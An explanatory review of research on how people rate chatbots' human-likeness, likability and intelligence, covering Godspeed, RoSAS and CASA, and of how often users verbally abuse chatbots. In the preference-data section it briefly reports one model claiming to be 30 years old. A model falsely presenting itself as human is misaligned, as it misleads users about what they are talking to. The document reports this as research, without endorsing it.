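# How people judge the human-likeness and likability of commercial chatbots, and how chatbots should respond to verbal abuse

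## What do people rate when they rate a chatbot?

A conversational agent is software that converses with people in text or speech. People usually call a text agent a chatbot and a spoken one a voice assistant. A commercial agent is one that a company offers to the public, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Early agents relied largely on rules that matched the user's words to patterns a programmer had foreseen and returned prewritten lines. Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and compose a new reply each time. The company instructs the model how to sound instead of writing the individual sentences. In *Mind the Style*, for example, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) made a friendly and a curt version of one ChatGPT-based navigation assistant by giving the model two sets of written instructions.

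Companies have a commercial reason to get that sound right, because people may refuse to use a product even if it works. Waytz, Heafner and Epley made this point in *The Mind in the Machine* about self-driving cars, which are of little benefit to buyers who don't trust them. An engineer can time an agent's replies and count its errors, but friendliness is an impression, and the usual way to measure it is to ask people.

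Four such impressions matter here. Anthropomorphism is how human-like a person perceives an agent to be. It is the user's judgement, not the design features (a name, a joke, a voice) that may prompt it. Perceived intelligence is how competent and knowledgeable the person thinks the agent is, whatever its real ability. Likability is how pleasant, friendly and kind the agent seems. Tone clarity is how easily the person can tell the attitude behind the agent's words, for instance whether "good for you" is praise or sarcasm. *UX Research on Conversational Human-AI Interaction* (2022), a literature review, lists other qualities that studies have measured, including perceived warmth, intimacy, naturalness and common ground.

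### The Godspeed questionnaire

Many researchers measure human-likeness, intelligence and likability with a set of questions from robotics. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, complained that robot engineers tended to write their own questionnaires, so nobody could compare results across laboratories. They gathered questions from earlier studies, put them into one format and named the set Godspeed.

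Each item is a pair of opposite words with the numbers 1 to 5 between them, and the rater marks the number that best fits their impression. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs, including fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike and unconscious/conscious. The perceived intelligence scale also has five, including incompetent/competent, ignorant/knowledgeable and foolish/sensible. Two other scales cover animacy (how alive the robot seems) and perceived safety (how anxious or relaxed the rater feels). Bartneck and colleagues preferred word pairs to statements like "I like this robot" partly because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

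A scale score is the average of a person's answers on that scale. The table shows made-up ratings of one chatbot by four users on the five likability pairs.

| Word pair | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dislike / like | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| unfriendly / friendly | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| unkind / kind | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| unpleasant / pleasant | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| awful / nice | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
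| Total | 20 | 14 | 23 | 12 |
| Likability score (total ÷ 5) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

The chatbot's mean likability is 3.45. Before reporting such a figure, researchers check that the five pairs move together, usually with a statistic named Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the totals).

If users who rate a chatbot as "friendly" also tend to rate it as "kind", the variance of their total scores is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1. In the invented data, the item variances sum to 5.92 and the variance of the totals is 26.25, so alpha is 5/4 × (1 − 5.92/26.25), or about 0.97. The usual minimum is 0.7. Bartneck and colleagues reported values between 0.84 and 0.92 for likability and between 0.86 and 0.93 for anthropomorphism.

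A high alpha shows that people's answers to the items are consistent with one another, but not that the items measure likability, and there is little evidence that Godspeed's do. The HRI Scale Database, which grades questionnaires for human–robot interaction on how their makers developed and tested them, gives Godspeed 23% in its entry *Godspeed scale* (2024). The reviewers found no test of validity and no factor analysis, the standard statistical check on whether items fall into the groups that the designers intended.

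Bartneck and colleagues warned against reading the scores as absolute values. A likability of 3.45 means little without a score for another agent, or another version of the same agent, to compare it with. They also expected the same experiment to give different results twenty years later, because people's knowledge and expectations of robots would have changed. Older chatbot scores are therefore weak evidence of how users would rate a similar agent now. In *Designing Style Matching Conversational Agents* (2019), for example, users gave a voice agent 2.2 out of 5 for human-likeness, 2.7 for intelligence and 3.4 for likability. These scores do suggest that people can quite like an agent that strikes them as a machine, which is why researchers measure human-likeness and likability separately.

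Godspeed was designed for robots and needs some adjustment for chatbots. One of its five anthropomorphism pairs is moving rigidly/moving elegantly, and a chatbot does not move. *Vibe Check* (2025) shortened the pair to rigid/elegant, which a reader can apply to prose. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), a trial with five participants, left out the anthropomorphism and animacy scales on the ground that they suit robots better than an AI without a body. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, gave the anthropomorphism scale to 1,101 people who had just talked with a version of Google's Gemini. Two papers that both report "Godspeed anthropomorphism" may therefore have used somewhat different questions.

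### Other scales, and other meanings of "human-like"

The Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS), published in 2017, draws on the psychology of how people judge each other. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024), it groups 18 single words under three headings. Warmth concerns whether another being intends to help or harm, and its words include happy, social, compassionate and emotional. Competence concerns whether that being has the ability to do so, and its words include capable, reliable and knowledgeable. Discomfort, which the designers did not explicitly define, includes scary, strange, awkward and aggressive. Raters mark how closely they associate each word with robots, commonly from 1 to 9. The database grades RoSAS at 85% because its designers ran the statistical checks that Godspeed lacks.

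RoSAS has no scale for human-likeness. Its closest scale is warmth, which includes "feeling" and "organic" as well as "compassionate", so an agent seems humanlike mainly by seeming to have emotions. RoSAS and Godspeed also classify some of the same words differently. Godspeed uses "responsive" and "interactive" to measure how alive an agent seems, while RoSAS uses them to measure competence. "Awful" is the low end of Godspeed's likability scale, but in RoSAS it is part of discomfort, which a rater can score high without scoring warmth low.

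The choice of scale can change what a study appears to find. Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025), in *Oh F\*\*k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, showed 76 students videos of a robot that bumped a table, knocked over a cup or dropped a pen, and then stayed silent, said something like "Oops", or swore. The swearing robot and the mild one both scored higher than the silent one on RoSAS warmth and competence, with no significant difference between them. But the mild robot scored higher than the swearing one on Godspeed likability, and the swearing robot scored worst on discomfort. A study that used only the warmth scale would have found no penalty for swearing. Much of the penalty came from one curse with religious connotations. When the researchers removed the table-bumping videos, which included that curse, the likability gap between mild and foul language disappeared.

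A third group of measures treats human-likeness as having a mind. For Waytz and colleagues, to anthropomorphise a thing is to credit it with a capacity to think and feel, and a human face or body is superficial. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. The average of these four ratings was the anthropomorphism score. Iris scored higher than the nameless self-driving car, which scored higher than the ordinary one. People also liked both self-driving cars more than the ordinary one, but they did not like Iris significantly more than the nameless version.

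Chatbot researchers have asked about mind more directly. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) had users rate on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the agent had intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs, emotions and a mind of its own. A user might agree that a chatbot anticipates and plans, the abilities covered by the car questions, but reject all of these statements.

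A chatbot that books a complicated journey without error but writes in clipped sentences would probably score well on the car questions, which reward foresight, and poorly on RoSAS warmth. A chatty agent that sympathizes about the delay and then books the wrong train could show the reverse. Either might score in the middle on Godspeed, depending on whether the rater takes "humanlike" to describe manner or mind. A finding that "people found the agent human-like" is therefore incomplete without the questions they were asked.

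A similar-looking questionnaire from the same group of psychologists measures how inclined the rater is to see minds in nonhuman things. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) reproduces its 15 questions, which ask, for example, to what extent a television set experiences emotions or the average fish has free will. Waytz and colleagues used it to confirm that their three groups of drivers did not differ in this tendency at the outset. *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale* argues that many respondents may find questions about the ocean's consciousness irrational, so a low score could reflect literal-mindedness more than a lack of the tendency.

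### Tone clarity

Tone clarity has no established scale. Researchers could ask people to rate a statement such as "I could tell what attitude the chatbot was taking towards me" from 1 to 5, but a new statement like this would be untested.

The closest published work is *Investigating Perceptions of Social Intelligence in Simulated Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Mariacher, Schlögl and Monz, 2021). It examines clarity, authenticity and empathy as components of social intelligence, the ability to get along with others and win their cooperation. Clarity here means the ability to express plainly what one thinks and wants. This is broader than tone clarity, since a message can state a price clearly and still leave the customer unsure whether the writer is annoyed.

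The team wrote 89 German lines for a shopping chatbot, some meant to sound authentic, some clear and some empathic. After an explanation of the three qualities, 55 students rated every line for all three on a scale from 1 to 10. The students had trouble telling the qualities apart. Clarity ratings correlated at 0.72 with authenticity and 0.63 with empathy (1 would be a perfect correlation), and the lines written to be clear also had the highest average authenticity rating.

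In a second step, 18 people bought shoes, a flight and groceries through three supposed chatbots on Facebook Messenger. A researcher behind each profile sent the prepared lines. Claire, whose lines were written to be clear, got the lowest clarity score of the three, and Deni, whose lines were written to be empathic, got the lowest empathy score. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had hardly noticed any difference in wording. They preferred whichever chatbot had finished the job fastest, and they understood clarity in terms of efficiency.

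The test had only eighteen participants, all running errands, and shoppers may care less about tone than someone who comes to a chatbot upset. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any single clarity score, since it may reflect general approval or a quick purchase instead of clarity. Researchers could measure tone clarity better by asking raters to name the attitude behind a reply, then comparing their answers with the attitude the writer intended.

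### Why people rate a machine for kindness at all

People will rate a program as kind or unkind without objecting to the question. The usual explanation comes from experiments that Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and others ran in the 1990s, which Reeves and Nass brought together in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. Their idea, called "computers are social actors" (CASA), is that people automatically apply social rules to a machine that uses social cues, such as language or a voice. Participants returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured a computer on their own team. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that they did so even while denying that a computer warranted such treatment.

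*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) cites one of these experiments, in which people rated a computer more favourably when it asked for the evaluation than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did. A chatbot that asks users to rate it at the end of a conversation may therefore get higher scores partly because users are being polite.

CASA does not imply that people mistake computers for humans. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) stresses that Nass's participants were fully aware that they were dealing with machines. A user can thank a chatbot, or swear at it, and afterwards sincerely rate it 1 on a scale from machinelike to humanlike. The Gemini study with 1,101 participants therefore used both a questionnaire and the language people used to describe the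 system, as a sign of attitudes that they might not report.

The main criticism of CASA is that the effect may have worn off. Heyselaar (2023) attempted a direct replication in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), participants did not apply social norms to an ordinary desktop computer, unlike participants in 1994. Other critics, cited in *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), argue that people have changed and that everyday use may dull the social response.

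The implications for chatbots depend on why desktop computers stopped producing the effect. If novelty caused the original effect, it should fade for chatbots too as people get used to them. If social cues caused it, it should be stronger than ever, because a fluent chatbot with a name gives far more of them than a desktop computer does. Heyselaar's replication cannot separate the two explanations, because desktop computers are now both familiar and, by current standards, poor in social cues. Researchers later reproduced some of the original findings with voice assistants, which is some evidence for the social cues explanation. The 1990s experiments offer little guidance on chatbots that remember their users from week to week, because they mostly involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules.

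### Who does the rating, and of how many agents

Researchers can give the same word pairs to people in very different positions. In the navigation study by Derner and colleagues, the raters were users who chatted with an assistant to find an embassy on a map and then answered questions about the assistant. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 participants read a scripted chat in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user, Alice, and picked the better of two apologies. Shippy and colleagues began with people who watched videos and later took their robot onto a campus.

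Scripts and videos let the experimenter show everyone the same words, whereas a language model in live conversation may phrase things differently for each user. But people who only read or watch a conversation have nothing at stake in it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), whose participants rated other people's conversations, acknowledges that flattery can please its target even when it is plainly insincere, while an outsider may be quicker to notice it and think less of the agent. Users and observers could also differ in how they judge an agent that ignores abuse, answers it kindly or hits back, because the observer has not just lost their own temper. Some newer questionnaires can be given to both groups. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) has slots in its wording for "I am" or "the user is", so that users and observers can answer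 matching questions.

Experimenters also choose how many agents each person rates. In a between-subjects design, each person uses only one version, as in the navigation study, where each chatbot user talked to either the friendly assistant or the curt one. This resembles ordinary use, where people seldom have a second version to compare. But some people rate everything highly, and a chatbot may score well because more of them were assigned to it by chance. Experimenters can reduce this risk by recruiting many people and assigning them to versions at random.

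In a within-subjects design, each person rates every version, so differences in how generously people rate cancel out and fewer participants are needed to detect an effect. But seeing one version can affect how people rate the next. A viewer who has just heard a robot say "Oops" will notice the swearing in the next clip, and may guess what the experiment is about. Shippy and colleagues varied the order of their videos and put a different clock in the background of each, to make it less obvious that the footage was the same. Direct comparison may also produce larger differences than a user would notice with a single agent. The forced choice in the apology study shows which of two replies people prefer, but not whether they would have liked either one on its own.

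## What makes a chatbot seem human-like and likable in ordinary conversation?

Human-likeness, likability and perceived intelligence do not reliably rise together. Friendly wording tends to make a chatbot seem both more human-like and more likable. But a scolding chatbot can seem as human as a friendly one while being no more likable than an impersonal one. A human name and face can also make an agent seem colder. Tone hardly affects how intelligent an agent seems, and what people have heard about it before they use it matters more.

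A designer can change a chatbot's identity (its name, picture or stated gender), its wording (formality, humour, small talk, whether it refers to itself as "I") and its responsiveness (how quickly and how closely its replies follow what the user wrote). The experiments that separate these cues most cleanly come from before 2025 and used prewritten replies. Their absolute scores are out of date, but the differences they found between versions of one chatbot may still hold, and newer experiments with language models partly check those differences.

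### Friendly wording

Vanderlyn, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *It seemed like an annoying woman*, asked 127 people in the United States to imagine they were students with questions about exam registration. Each person put the same questions to one of three versions of a chatbot, which gave identical information in different styles. When asked about registering after the deadline, the impersonal version said, without using "I" or "you", that the examination office does not accept late registrations. The empathetic version began with "I'm really sorry" and explained what the rule meant for the student. The matter-of-fact version began with "You have to pay attention to registration deadlines!"

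Users then rated the chatbot on Godspeed scales from 1 to 5. The empathetic version scored 0.94 points higher than the impersonal one for human-likeness and 0.74 higher for likability. The matter-of-fact version scored 0.77 points higher than the impersonal one for human-likeness but only 0.08 higher for likability, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven of its users complained that it was rude or harsh. The researchers also asked about intelligence but reported no significant difference between the styles.

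This result makes sense if people judge a chatbot's human-likeness by how much it resembles people in general, including unpleasant ones, such as a clerk who tells a student off for missing a deadline.

The word "I" may have helped the empathetic version seem human. That version used it twice as often as the matter-of-fact one, and 13 of its users cited the pronoun as a reason the chatbot seemed human, compared with two users of the matter-of-fact version. But the styles differed in many other ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of one word. Also, most users of the impersonal version, which never used "I", found nothing odd about its absence.

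A few stock phrases can change how people rate a chatbot. In *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, Heppner, Schiffhauer and Seelmeyer (2024) showed 168 people nine short exchanges in which a bot replied to posts. In one, a user complains that a new graphics card is making an unbearable noise, and the bot explains that some cards whine harmlessly under a heavy load. One group saw only plain explanations like this. A second group saw replies with added friendly phrases, such as "Oh no! I'm sorry to hear that." A third saw replies that began by turning the post into a question ("Your graphics card is making an unbearable noise?"). The last group saw both additions. The table gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

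| Style of reply | Human-likeness | Warmth | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation | 2.76 | 2.29 | 5.45 | 3.57 |
| With friendly phrases | 3.58 | 3.84 | 5.43 | 3.06 |
| With the post repeated as a question | 2.85 | 2.63 | 5.15 | 3.93 |
| With both | 3.18 | 3.57 | 5.10 | 3.90 |

The friendly phrases raised ratings of warmth by about 1.5 points and human-likeness by 0.8 points, but did not change ratings of competence. Average human-likeness stayed below the midpoint of 4, so readers still leaned towards calling the bot a machine. Competence ratings may have stayed the same because every version contained the same explanation and, as Heppner and colleagues point out, the bot had no real task that could show its competence.

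### Responsiveness

Repeating the user's post did not significantly raise warmth or human-likeness, and readers reported more discomfort when a reply included the repeated question than when it had only the friendly phrases. The researchers suspect that the questions seemed repetitive and mechanical. Repeating a sentence is also poor evidence that a bot understood it.

Language models can respond to the substance of a message, and users seem to notice. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, then say what, if anything, had made it feel like or unlike talking to a human. About 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective, 23% the speed of its replies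 and 18% its authenticity. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality, warmth or a soul.

Yet when asked about consciousness directly in the questionnaire, 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious. A rating scale can apparently draw out an opinion that users would never have volunteered. The counts of open answers also combine good and bad mentions. They show what people paid attention to, but not how much each cue affected their ratings.

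Fast replies can please users while also making a chatbot seem less human. In the exam study, 27 participants praised the chatbot's immediate replies, but three disliked them because they broke the illusion of talking to a person.

### Names, faces and gender

A name and a portrait are the easiest human touches to add, but they can backfire. For *How Effective Are Anthropomorphic Chatbots?* (2024), Tsai and Chuan had 168 people in Taiwan talk to a chatbot on a Red Bull website for at least three minutes in late 2019. Half of the versions had a human name, Xiao-Luo, and a picture of a human face. The others introduced themselves as Red Bull's chatbot and had a product image. The researchers also varied the wording. The plain versions were friendly but brief. The chatty ones asked how the user's day was going, used the user's name, joked about needing a Red Bull and sent emojis and memes.

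Chatty wording raised the chatbot's average warmth rating from 4.30 to 4.86 on a seven-point scale, while a human name and face lowered it from 5.33 to 3.83. The name and face also made the chatbot seem more human. In a pretest, other people who saw screenshots rated Xiao-Luo, which had both, 3.94 out of 7 for human-likeness, compared with 2.06 for the bot with a product image.

One possible explanation is that a human face leads people to expect human conversation, so flat replies disappoint them. The results partly fit this, since chatty wording raised Xiao-Luo's warmth from 3.09 to 4.46 but made no significant difference to the bot with the product image. However, Xiao-Luo still seemed colder than the product-image bot when both were chatty, which disappointment at flat replies cannot explain. The experiment used only one name and one portrait, so participants may have disliked this particular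 face. Tsai and Chuan acknowledge that earlier research had found benefits from human names and faces. Their study gives a reason to test a portrait before using it, but is weaker evidence that portraits do harm in general.

Users may also assign an agent a gender that its designer never gave it. The exam chatbot had no name or picture. When Vanderlyn and colleagues asked 127 participants to choose a gender for it, 85 chose "genderless". Of the 12 people who saw a gender in the impersonal version, ten chose male. Participants who saw a gender in the empathetic version usually chose their own gender. The phrase in the paper's title comes from a woman who used the matter-of-fact version and found it bossy. Since no version stated a gender, the study does not show how stating one would change the ratings.

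### Human-like behaviour in language models

Researchers can change many of a language model's cues at once by changing its instructions. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. The most human-like version had a human name, a human emoji as its picture, an informal tone and replies that varied in length and speed. It was also warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The most machinelike version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual manner.

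The human-like version scored 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machinelike to humanlike. The name, informality and uneven timing alone accounted for about 0.2 points, as did warmth and sociability alone. None of these features significantly changed ratings of intelligence, competence or consciousness. The finding agrees with older studies of prewritten chatbots, but it cannot show whether the name, tone or timing accounted for most of the effect.

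The experiment with 1,101 Gemini users in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* produced a larger gap. On average, people rated a version instructed to behave in many human-like ways 4.0 out of 5 for human-likeness, and a version instructed to avoid those behaviours 3.25. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because their instructions differed and one used a single question while the other averaged the answers to four.

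The same researchers compared four commercial models from 2024: Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They listed 14 human-like behaviours, including expressing empathy, validating the user's feelings, and claiming to have emotions or a body. A copy of Gemini then played the user in 960 five-exchange conversations with each model, and three language models labelled the replies for these behaviours.

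All four products behaved similarly. Each used first-person pronouns in more than half of its messages and validated the user in more than half. Human-like behaviour was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching and less common in those about careers or everyday planning. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Ratings of single replies, like those in the graphics card study, may therefore miss much of what makes a chatbot seem human over a whole conversation.

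These figures are counts of what the models wrote and do not show which product people liked best. However, crowdworkers also rated both sides of some of the conversations. The four products averaged 3.47 out of 5 for human-likeness, while the copy of Gemini that played the user averaged 4.46. Gemini was also one of the four products, so how human it appears seems to depend a good deal on its role and instructions.

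### Several days of friendly chat

People might warm to a chatbot over days, which a short experiment cannot detect. Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, tested this with 52 people recruited at a university in Singapore. For five evenings, participants talked to GPT-4o as a friend for at least five minutes, and for another five they wrote a journal instead. About half did the chat week first, and everyone rated AI at the end of each week.

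Participants rated AI as more alive after the chat week than after the journaling week (3.28 compared with 3.00 out of 5) and as more empathetic (68 compared with 52 out of 100). Likability was almost the same after both weeks (3.73 and 3.77), and perceived intelligence was 3.70 both times. Human-likeness was somewhat higher after the chat week (3.20 compared with 2.98), but the difference was not statistically significant.

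Ho and colleagues suggest that users may see chatbots as a separate kind of living entity rather than as human-like, but their results don't support so sharp a distinction. The gap was 0.22 points in human-likeness and 0.28 in animacy, and a larger study might have found both statistically significant.

The results for likability and intelligence are more informative because the differences were close to zero. Participants credited the chatbot with more understanding but did not like it more. However, the researchers took no ratings before the experiment, and participants who chatted first may have carried their impressions into the journaling week. That would make the effect of friendly chat look smaller than it was.

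*ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), a study of conversational agents in cars, found a similar pattern. People rated an agent based on ChatGPT 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than a scripted one for human-likeness, likability and intelligence, but these differences were not statistically significant. Animacy was the only Godspeed scale on which the two agents differed significantly.

### Perceived intelligence and expectations

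In the ten-country study, 90% of participants rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat intelligent and 68% rated it as at least somewhat human-like. A good language model can converse smoothly and also give knowledgeable answers, so it can score well on both scales without one impression producing the other. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made the same model more human-like, users did not think it was more intelligent.

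The way a chatbot is introduced can change how people judge it, even though a change of tone does not. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 in OpenAI's family and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's. A web page first introduced the model truthfully to a third of the participants and presented it to the others as a more advanced or less advanced model from the same family. Participants then worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

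People who expected a better model than the one they were about to use rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used, not on how it was described.

Morabito and colleagues also found that the quality of the work predicted almost none of the change in each person's ratings. Ratings rose when people felt the model had met their expectations and when they had grown more confident in working with it. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between descriptions, because a generally satisfied person may give high marks on every question. The comparison avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

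Given these results, if people rate one company's chatbot as more intelligent than another's, their ratings may reflect the companies' reputations as well as the chatbots. A fair comparison of products would therefore have to hide their names.

An older experiment seems to show the opposite effect. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), Stanford researchers gave nearly 300 people the same agent with different descriptions. People found the agent more usable, and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, when the description compared it to a toddler rather than a trained professional. This held even when the agent performed at a human level. Descriptions that stressed warmth also made people more cooperative.

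The two findings are compatible. A modest description can lead to a pleasant surprise, and in the 2026 study, too, people who had expected a worse model raised their ratings after using it, though their ratings stayed below those of people who had expected a better one. The two studies also asked different questions. A person can think a modestly advertised agent is less intelligent and still be happier to use it again.

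The Stanford researchers apply their result to two Microsoft chatbots that shared the same underlying technology. Xiaoice, which Microsoft presented in China as a sympathetic listener, gained millions of users. Tay, its English-language counterpart, had a brasher description and attracted people who set out to provoke it. This contrast fits the theory, but the chatbots also differed in language and audience, so the descriptions may explain only part of the difference in how people responded.

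### Whether people want human-like text

Seeming human would be a poor goal if users preferred answers that sound less so. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked for such a preference in more than 400,000 examples of text. Their measure of human-like tone, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely a text s is to follow certain words:

HumT(s) = log [P("He said s" or "She said s") ÷ P("It said s")].

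Text scores as human-like here when it sounds like a particular individual. "Hello!" scores above zero because a person is more likely than a thing to say it, while computer code scores below zero. A dry manual also gets a low score, although a human wrote it. Text that scored high also tended to sound socially close, warm, feminine and low in status, by the researchers' related measures.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to five collections of answers with preference judgements. People judged the answers in four of them, and the language model GPT-4 judged those in the fifth, UltraFeedback. In all five, the preferred answers sounded less human-like on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, a set of conversations with participants from 75 countries, where preferred answers had an average score of 0.04 and rejected ones 0.08. The score is a logarithm, so this gap means the preferred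 answers were roughly 4% less human-like. Greetings were an exception, with preferred replies 3% more human-like.

Tone may not explain these choices, because the two answers in a pair often came from different models, which could differ in accuracy as well as style. In one example, users preferred a reply to "how old are you?" that identified the chatbot as an AI over another model's claim to be 30. They may have objected to the falsehood rather than the human-like tone.

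A more direct test gave a less clear result. The researchers retrained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs of answers from these collections in which the preferred answer was the less human-like one. Annotators compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 prompts. They preferred the retrained model on 40% of prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tone may explain little of even this small lead, because the preferred answers in the training pairs may also have been better in other ways.

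The annotators' comments show why they disagreed. Some found the original model friendly and engaging, while others found it too friendly. Those who preferred the retrained model often described its answers as less wordy and more to the point. One annotator disliked it when an AI implied it was sorry, reasoning that an AI does not feel things.

This may be consistent with the exam study, where users liked the empathetic chatbot best. Those users rated a chatbot after a whole conversation about a stressful situation, whereas the people in the preference data mostly chose between two answers. Someone can find a talkative assistant likable and still want the shorter answer to a programming question.

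The traits people want in a chatbot seem to depend a good deal on the task. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents*, let 327 office workers adjust a chatbot with sliders for formality, personification, empathy, sociability and humour. Participants wanted more formality for customer service and coding, and more empathy, sociability and personification for wellbeing and games. People in technical jobs wanted less personification than people in business roles. For most traits, the average choice was around the middle of the scale. People may really prefer moderate levels, but some people avoid the ends of any slider, and averaging can hide strong preferences in both directions.

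Zhang and Abdullah (2026), in *AI Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Consumer Decision-Making*, also favour moderation. In three experiments with 832 people in total, they found that the outcomes of consumers' decisions improved as a chatbot became more human-like, up to a point, and then got worse. Since they measured decisions rather than liking, their result does not show that people like a moderately human-like chatbot best.

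### Differences between countries

Most of these experiments took place in a single country, and the ratings may not carry over to others. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared ten countries and found that they fell into two groups. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated GPT-4o's human-likeness 3.98 out of 5 on average, while those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between heavy and light users of AI. They rose with age up to a point and then declined.

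The gap between the two groups of countries is large compared with the 0.39 points that the researchers gained by redesigning the chatbot. Some of the gap may arise because people in some countries choose the ends of a rating scale more readily than people in others. The samples were also small, with 200 participants from the United States and 100 from each of the other countries. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but with only ten countries, the correlation of 0.52 was not statistically significant.

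The effect of the redesign varied by country. The most human-like version scored significantly higher than the most machinelike one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Egypt and India were already in the high-scoring group, so their scores may have had less room to rise. That explanation does not fit Japan, which was in the low-scoring group, or Brazil, where the redesign raised scores that were already high. A more human-like design choice could also increase trust and engagement in one country and reduce them in another.

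General ideas about a culture can also be a poor guide to such differences. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that Japan was among the four countries where people saw the chatbot as least human. Yet they also mention the view that Japanese traditions, which attribute spirit to objects, may make people more open to seeing AI as human-like.

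## How often do people abuse chatbots, and what sets it off?

Recent estimates of verbal abuse range from under 1% of messages to a third of users. Both could be roughly right, because one is a share of messages and the other is a share of users. Chatbot errors are the most common trigger. A human-like design can make people more frustrated by those errors but milder in what they say about them.

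### What researchers count

Verbal abuse means insults, threats, swearing or sexual harassment directed at the chatbot, such as "You useless idiot." It does not include "My landlord is an idiot, help me write to him" or a request for a racist joke. A filter that searches for the word "idiot" would flag both of the messages that contain it. A human reader could tell them apart but could not read millions of messages.

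The rate of abuse also depends on whether researchers count messages or users. If every message had a 0.9% chance of being abusive, whoever sent it, the chance that a user would be abusive at least once in 45 messages would be 1 − 0.991^45, or about 33%. A researcher could accurately report the same behaviour as abuse in 0.9% of messages or by a third of users. Real abuse is less evenly spread, because someone who has just been hostile is much more likely than other users to be hostile again, so it would take more than 45 messages each for a third of users to have been abusive.

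Older figures are easy to misread because they measure different things. In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) give a figure of about 10% for users who behave aggressively, for instance by swearing when an agent makes an error. *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) also cites 10%, but as the share of words typed to Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot, that related to insulting or offensive language. This is a far higher level of abuse than 10% of users behaving aggressively. The same paper mentions a telephone project in which only 2% of calls ended with a recognisably annoyed caller. Some reports go as high as 40%, but that figure means little without knowing whether it refers to users, conversations or words.

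### Surveys and a vendor's figures

In November 2026 Searchable, a marketing company, published the most widely reported recent estimate. According to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, Searchable found that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they used were derogatory. That rate, about 0.19%, is roughly a fiftieth of the Jabberwacky figure, although the Jabberwacky count may have covered a wider range of language.

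Searchable analysed messages rather than asking people questions, though news reports often call this a survey. 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the sample as 8 million messages from September 2025 to September 2026, apparently volunteered by users, who may not be typical. Searchable also benefits from the publicity a striking number brings. NEWStalk 870 describes the measure as a count of swear words and slurs, which does not show whom users were swearing at.

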